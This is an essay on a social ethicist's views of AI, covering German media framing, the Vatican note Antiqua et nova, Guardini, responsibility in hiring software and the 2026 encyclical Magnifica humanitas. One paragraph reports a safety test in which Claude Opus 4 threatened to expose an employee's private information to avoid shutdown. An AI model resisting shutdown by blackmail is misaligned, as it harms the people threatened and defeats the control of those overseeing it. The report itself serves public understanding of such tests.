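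This observation is useful because a risk class looks more factual than it is. A company can count the suitable applicants its software passed over, but someone still has to decide how many are too many. The facts can also be hard to establish. After the EU adopted risk classes in the AI Act, researchers tried to sort 628 German AI start-ups into them. According to appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, far more were high-risk than the European Commission had originally assumed, and the start-ups were hard for both software and human reviewers to sort because details about how customers would use a product were missing.

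### Robots, agents and the systems nobody notices

In the 2023 report, Endres and Filipović apply the idea that talk about AI has moral consequences to two common images of AI. One is of a future technology, and the other, which they take from the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, is of an "embodied counterpart" (*verkörpertes Gegenüber*), such as a humanoid robot. People who hold these images expect to find AI in the future or in robots, so they overlook software that already influences what they read and how they feel and behave. Even the term "artificial intelligence" can mislead, because it recalls science fiction, while quite simple algorithmic systems can have massive effects on people's lives.

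The German figures support this criticism only in part. In Fischer and Puschmann's sample of 300 articles, the most common subjects were digital infrastructure, with 60 articles, and everyday assistants such as Siri, with 54. Journalists were therefore writing about ordinary technology well before 2020. They wrote much less about areas where AI is used to make decisions about people, such as assessing job applications. Health care came up in 26 articles and education in four, with personnel management and the public sector in between.

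Since the 2022 essay, AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, have come into wide use. People who have just asked AI to book a trip or write a program find it hard to keep thinking of it as a technology of the future, so the essay's criticism of that view has lost much of its force. The image of AI as a counterpart persists in a different form. An agent needs no body, but it takes instructions and answers in sentences, so its user can easily think of it as a colleague. In 2020 the Enquete Commission recommended that intelligent systems should mainly support people in solving problems and not solve them on their own, as MIRMI reported, but companies now buy agents because they work on their own.

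The criticism remains strongest for people who do not use the agent but are affected by what it does, such as an applicant whose file a recruiter gives it to read.

Some writers turn the criticism into an argument against worrying about advanced AI. In a text published by the Kulturpolitische Gesellschaft (2025), a German association for cultural policy, the author complains that debates about a strong AI that might subjugate humanity distract from the far more real dangers of weak AI, which is already at work unnoticed in people's devices. Endres and Filipović do not rank the dangers this way. They say that utopias and dystopias can hide what existing systems do, but can also help people reflect on technology and serve as warnings. Filipović gives no view in either the essay or the report on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. His criticism is compatible with taking that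 possibility seriously, as long as people also look at the systems around them.

The Enquete Commission had another reason for focusing on weak AI. In the extracts published by Schröder and Röspel, its members wrote that no existing system came close to human abilities and that this was very unlikely to change in the short or medium term. In 2020 that was a sensible basis for advising lawmakers on the next few years. AI has since advanced much faster than the commission expected, so lawmakers can no longer set advanced systems aside for the same reason.

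Warnings about advanced AI now often concern products that people can already use. The Bundestag paper on safety tests describes how Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. According to the paper, the model acted to protect itself in 84 per cent of the scenarios. A newspaper could easily illustrate this with a sinister robot. Readers would then miss that a company using such a model needs to know what private information the model can reach and who can switch it off.

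## Humans and machines: his 2025 critique of the Vatican's note on AI

In January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It rejects the assumption that AI thinks much as humans do, which people easily make when they treat an AI agent as a colleague. Filipović reviewed the note that March for the website of the Catholic journal *Communio*, and published a longer English version of the review in May. According to Kathpress' *Wiener Sozialethiker*, he praised the note as up to date and found its view of the human being "astonishingly sensitive and modern". He also thought that it drew the line between humans and technology too simply and did not extend to politics.

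### How the note separates human intelligence from AI

*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's note, begins by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". Applied to a machine, the word means that the machine performs certain tasks. In the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Human intelligence, the note argues, belongs to the whole person and is bound up with emotions, creativity and a moral and religious sense. The note concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

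This rests on an account of the human being from Christian tradition. Body and soul form a single nature, so the mind does not normally know anything without the body. Paragraphs 18 to 20 of the note add that people learn with and through others, and that human intelligence finds its fullest expression in dialogue, collaboration and solidarity. The note traces this to God, whom Christians understand as a communion of three persons. Paragraph 26 describes the person as "spiritual, cognitive, embodied, and relational". The note's examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, and a friend who knows the right word to say.

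Filipović traces the note's argument that humans alone can understand and reflect on reality as a whole, because they have bodies and relationships (paragraph 33), and that this makes them free and therefore moral actors (paragraph 39). By this argument, AI cannot understand reality as a whole. The dicasteries write that it has no body and learns from records of other people's experience, and that it cannot currently replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships.

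"Currently" is hard to reconcile with the "inherent limitations" that *Antiqua et nova* ascribes to AI one paragraph earlier. No future system could overcome inherent limits, but if the limits are only current, the line between humans and machines may have to be redrawn. The note also describes AI systems as typically "narrow", each designed for a limited function such as translating or classifying images, which is already out of date because a single agent can now do all of this and much else. That does not refute the note's main claim, because it defines human intelligence by what a person is and not by how many tasks a person can do. But this definition also means that no achievement by a machine could count against the claim, which depends entirely on whether the note's account of the human being is right.

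### Can anyone stand outside technology?

Filipović thinks it largely is. *Antiqua et nova* avoids reducing a human being to reason, consciousness or an isolated individual, and it treats the search for truth as a process based on experience, which suits a pragmatist.

He then asks whether one can consider bodies and relationships apart from technology at all. According to the note, openness to truth and goodness is a decisive human characteristic. But in his view, people can "only ever" approach truth and goodness with the help of technology or other means of knowing. An astronomer knows the moons of Jupiter through a telescope, and a monk who prays the Psalms relies on writing and bookbinding. Filipović says the dicasteries overlook that nobody can approach reality from a non-technical position, not even someone trying to distinguish the human from the technical.

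The title "Antiqua et nova" means "old and new" and alludes to a verse in Matthew's Gospel. Filipović points out that the evangelist mentions the new first, while the Vatican's note starts from tradition and looks at the new through it. This suggests that the note largely settles what a human being is before it addresses what machines do to people.

The dicasteries could have found Filipović's point in paragraph 2 of their own note, where they write that one cannot ask what it means to be human without considering our scientific and technological abilities. The artisan in their example, too, presumably sees the form in the wood partly because he has spent years working with a chisel.

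The strength of the objection depends on what counts as a tool. If Filipović includes ideas and language, as the pragmatists included ideas, his claim is hard to deny but tells us little about machines. If he means only manufactured things, "only ever" is too strong, because a child needs no device to notice that a playmate is sad. The difference between humans and machines remains on either reading, just as someone who has worn glasses since childhood can still tell the glasses from the eye. But the objection does show that people who draw this distinction have already learned to see with the help of technology, so they should expect to correct the distinction.

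Filipović calls his own objection "not particularly compelling", since the note is not hostile to technology. He cares more about the different view of AI that the objection makes possible, in which AI is a means of pursuing the true and the good.

### Relations with machines

Filipović argues that if truth is relational, relationships with machines can help people understand it. He accepts that these relationships may differ in kind from those between people, but says they change how people see themselves and the world, and that ChatGPT is only the beginning. He therefore asks which relations matter, how they affect people, and what design challenges follow. He calls this a key question that literature, film and science are already addressing, but does not pursue it further.

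Filipović takes the first step in this argument without enough care, because he uses "relational" in a weaker sense than the note does. In paragraphs 18 to 20 of the note, being relational means being able to give oneself in love, and by the note's account a chatbot has no self to give. His conclusion still holds, because something can change a person without loving them. A pupil who asks a chatbot the questions she is ashamed to ask in class may come to think of herself as good at mathematics, or as someone who cannot begin without help.

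Two years earlier, in their report on ethical judgement, he and Endres had described AI as a mediator between people and the world that affects what they see of it. A search engine, for example, determines which pages people find, but they hardly notice it because they are looking at the pages. When he writes in 2025 about relationships with machines, he seems to bring back the humanoid counterpart that he and Endres had warned against.

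A chatbot is both, however, because the pupil talks to it and it also selects what she learns about the French Revolution. Because it mediates what she learns, she should be able to see where an answer comes from and look for what it leaves out. Its designers also have to decide how it should talk with her, including whether it should flatter her, remember what she confides, or encourage her to ask her teacher. Filipović's question about design is more general, but it leads to decisions like these.

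### Who answers when technology has shaped the person

If machines help form people, it is harder to say who is responsible for a decision. Suppose the recruiter from the hiring example has used ranking software for ten years. She now looks first for an unbroken career, because the people at the top of her lists always had one. One day the software is down, and she rejects the woman who had interrupted her career to nurse her father. Is the recruiter still responsible for this decision, which she made without the software but by a standard she learned from using it?

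The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the government and parliament, addressed the underlying issue in its March 2023 opinion, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and machine"). The Council holds that only beings who act intentionally can act in the full sense. Machines can change the world greatly, but they do not act in this sense, so they cannot bear moral responsibility. The Council also recognises that technology in turn affects the people who use it. It therefore asks whether each use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's ability to direct their own actions. One of its worries is that people trust a system's suggestions too readily, so that the suggestions effectively become decisions.

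The Council and the Vatican agree that only humans are moral actors. The Council's argument from the concept of action has the advantage that people can accept it without believing in a soul.

Nothing in Filipović's essay contradicts this. He reports the note's claim that humans are free and therefore moral actors, and questions only whether one can describe them without their tools. He does not write that machines act or bear responsibility, or that their influence excuses anyone. He also does not say what happens to responsibility when a machine has helped form the person who bears it. His earlier work goes a little further. If only a human being can bear responsibility, as the Enquete Commission insisted, and people need freedom of action to do so, as he and Endres held, then the human is always responsible, but for less when a system leaves less freedom. He has not worked out how much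 less.

His argument can be extended without contradicting anything he says. Parents, schools and languages also form people, yet we still hold adults responsible for what they do. Their responsibility depends on whether they can still examine what formed them. The recruiter can do this if she reads some files before she sees the ranking, compares her choices with the software's, and has to give reasons for both. If her employer allows her thirty seconds per file and reprimands her whenever she departs from the list, she is much less responsible and her employer is more so. The designers are also more responsible if they make it hard for her to disagree with the software. Filipović's question about design is therefore also one about responsibility, although he does not present it that way.

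### The missing step from ethics to politics

Paragraph 42 of *Antiqua et Nova* calls for evaluating the ends and means of each application of AI, as well as the "overall vision" it incorporates, to ensure that they respect human dignity and promote the common good. Filipović agrees, because he thinks technology reshapes the world through this vision. He adds that AI is also a tool that people can use well or badly. These two views are compatible as long as "tool" isn't taken to mean "neutral". For example, fair and prejudiced employers can both use ranking software, but both then accept that people can be ranked on a single scale.

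The same paragraph calls for governance at all levels of society, in accordance with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Filipović regrets that the note goes no further and does not take up the debate about regulating AI globally, even in its section on warfare. He commends the sections on work, health care, education, disinformation, data protection and ecology for their clarity, but he finds a political perspective missing, along with any discussion of how to get from ethics to design.

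His example is paragraph 53, where the dicasteries express "significant ethical concerns" about a few companies' power over the most widely used AI. Filipović shares the concern and asks what anyone can do about it or, in the German version quoted by Kathpress, what "we" can think of to change this deplorable state of affairs.

The dicasteries write especially for those who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. These readers do not draft treaties, which might excuse the dicasteries for offering only an expression of concern. But Kathpress also lists companies, governments and international organisations among the addressees, and they might reasonably expect more.

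Filipović's own answer is another question: how can we democratise AI and make it a public good (*öffentliches Gut*)? He writes that AI can genuinely promote the common good on a global scale only in this way. But he proposes no institutions for this, and the essay contains no plan for a supervisory authority, a publicly owned model or a limit on what one company may control. He thus leaves out much the same step as the note he criticises. A short review does not have to include a political programme, but after two years on a parliamentary commission he could have named a few options and said which he preferred.

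Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, as with street lighting. AI services don't fit this definition, because providers can exclude people and every answer uses computing power. Filipović presumably means that society should provide or control AI for everyone's benefit. A government could build computing centres and open them to universities and small firms, a company could release a model for anyone to download and alter, or a parliament could regulate the largest providers as it regulates electricity companies. These are different approaches, so more detail would have helped.

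Any of these would reduce the power of a few companies, but none would automatically make AI democratic. People can download a model without having had a say in how a company trained it, and a state that owns a model may use it mainly to help the governing party. By the standard of participatory justice, people should have free access to such systems and also be able to help decide what the systems are for.

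Filipović's "only" is also too strong. A refugee who uses a company's translation program to describe her symptoms to a doctor already benefits, and this serves the common good in a small way. His argument would be stronger if he said that the company can raise the price or withdraw the program at any time, and that she has no say in it.

He is still interested in the power of the technology industry. According to his University of Vienna research profile, he co-organised an event in December 2025 on politics, religion and "AI capitalism", with the investor Peter Thiel as the case study.

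### Guardini and power over power

The collection Filipović published in 2026 includes an 18-page chapter on technology and the human being as a person. According to the subtitle listed by the University of Vienna, it discusses Romano Guardini's *Das Ende der Neuzeit* ("The End of the Modern World") of 1950. Guardini (1885–1968), a Catholic theologian and philosopher of religion, was a much sterner critic of technology than Filipović is in his review.

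Gerl-Falkovitz and Wladika (2025), in *Der Mensch*, trace Guardini's criticism to the letters he wrote from Lake Como from 1923. He thought that an increasingly technical world would eventually make human beings technical too, and he blamed modern people's "hubris of autonomy", their belief that they owe themselves to nobody. As a remedy he called for "power over power" (*Macht über die Macht*). He also saw human beings as unfinished. In his theology, God creates things by command but persons by calling them, which enables them to answer.

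This gives responsibility a religious basis that Filipović's review does not mention. Both men assume that technology forms the people who use it, but Guardini saw mainly a danger in this, while Filipović also sees a way towards truth. Guardini's remedy is open to the complaint Filipović made about the Vatican's note. "Power over power" describes an attitude, so a parliament that wanted to curb a dominant AI company would still have to work out how.

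### Whether *Magnifica humanitas* fills the gap

The Vatican returned to the subject on 25 May 2026 with a much more authoritative document, *Magnifica humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), the pope's first encyclical, which is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a papal letter with great authority in the Catholic Church, though it is not infallible. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*, the letter on the industrial revolution from which the Church's social teaching developed.

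Filipović does not appear to have published a response to the encyclical. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a notice on his department's website at the University of Vienna, refers readers to a collection of statements by Christian social ethicists. Any comparison between the encyclical and his objections is therefore someone else's.

Pope Leo XIV's view of humans and machines is close to Filipović's. Kathpress' *Die erste Enzyklika von Papst Leo XIV* quotes Leo as calling AI "already an environment that surrounds us" and a power that people have to deal with. An environment affects even those who have never chosen to use it. Leo also keeps the older language of tools, which can do harm if people do not direct them towards the good, and he insists that technology must not dominate human beings.

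Pope Leo XIV is more political than the dicasteries were. He wants rules based on values and control by society, and writes that people must not only regulate AI but also "disarm" it and make it hospitable to life. He warns that small, highly influential groups can steer information and consumption and shape democratic processes, as quoted in Sonnenseite's *Pope Leo XIV warns against the misuse of AI*, which relies on a summary by the German news programme *Tagesschau*. The third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* includes a section on responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI.

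In *"AI" as a Challenge to Human Dignity*, Kirchschlaeger (2026) reads the encyclical as a call for global regulation with independent and effective oversight. If he is right, Leo has taken up the debate that Filipović found missing from the note. Kirchschlaeger has a stake in this reading because, according to his university's introduction to the article, the Pope is continuing Francis's support for two proposals from Kirchschlaeger's own research. Kathpress reports that Kirchschlaeger wants a United Nations agency for AI.

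Schauf, in *The Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas and the Renewal of the Social Market Economy*, a discussion paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, argues that the encyclical identifies five areas for new kinds of regulation. Academics in the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt's *Safeguarding the human* read it as a warning against concentrated power and a call for regulation, but find it not detailed enough in places. A letter to the whole Catholic world can hardly include detailed legislation, so governments still have to do much of the work of turning ethics into design.

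The encyclical gives less support to the idea of AI as a public good. In the passage quoted by Sonnenseite, Leo is especially concerned about uses of AI that involve public goods and fundamental rights, which is different from asking that AI itself be a public good. For example, software that allocates council flats affects a public good, but a city can supervise it closely while a private company still owns it. The encyclical's second chapter could support Filipović's stronger idea, because it has a section on the universal destination of goods, the Catholic principle that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. Applying this principle to AI models and the computing centres that run them would give their owners duties to people who will never be their customers, but would not necessarily require the owners to share control.

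A global regulator like the UN agency Kirchschlaeger wants could make a dominant company's software safer without giving job applicants, tenants or clerks any say in what the company builds.
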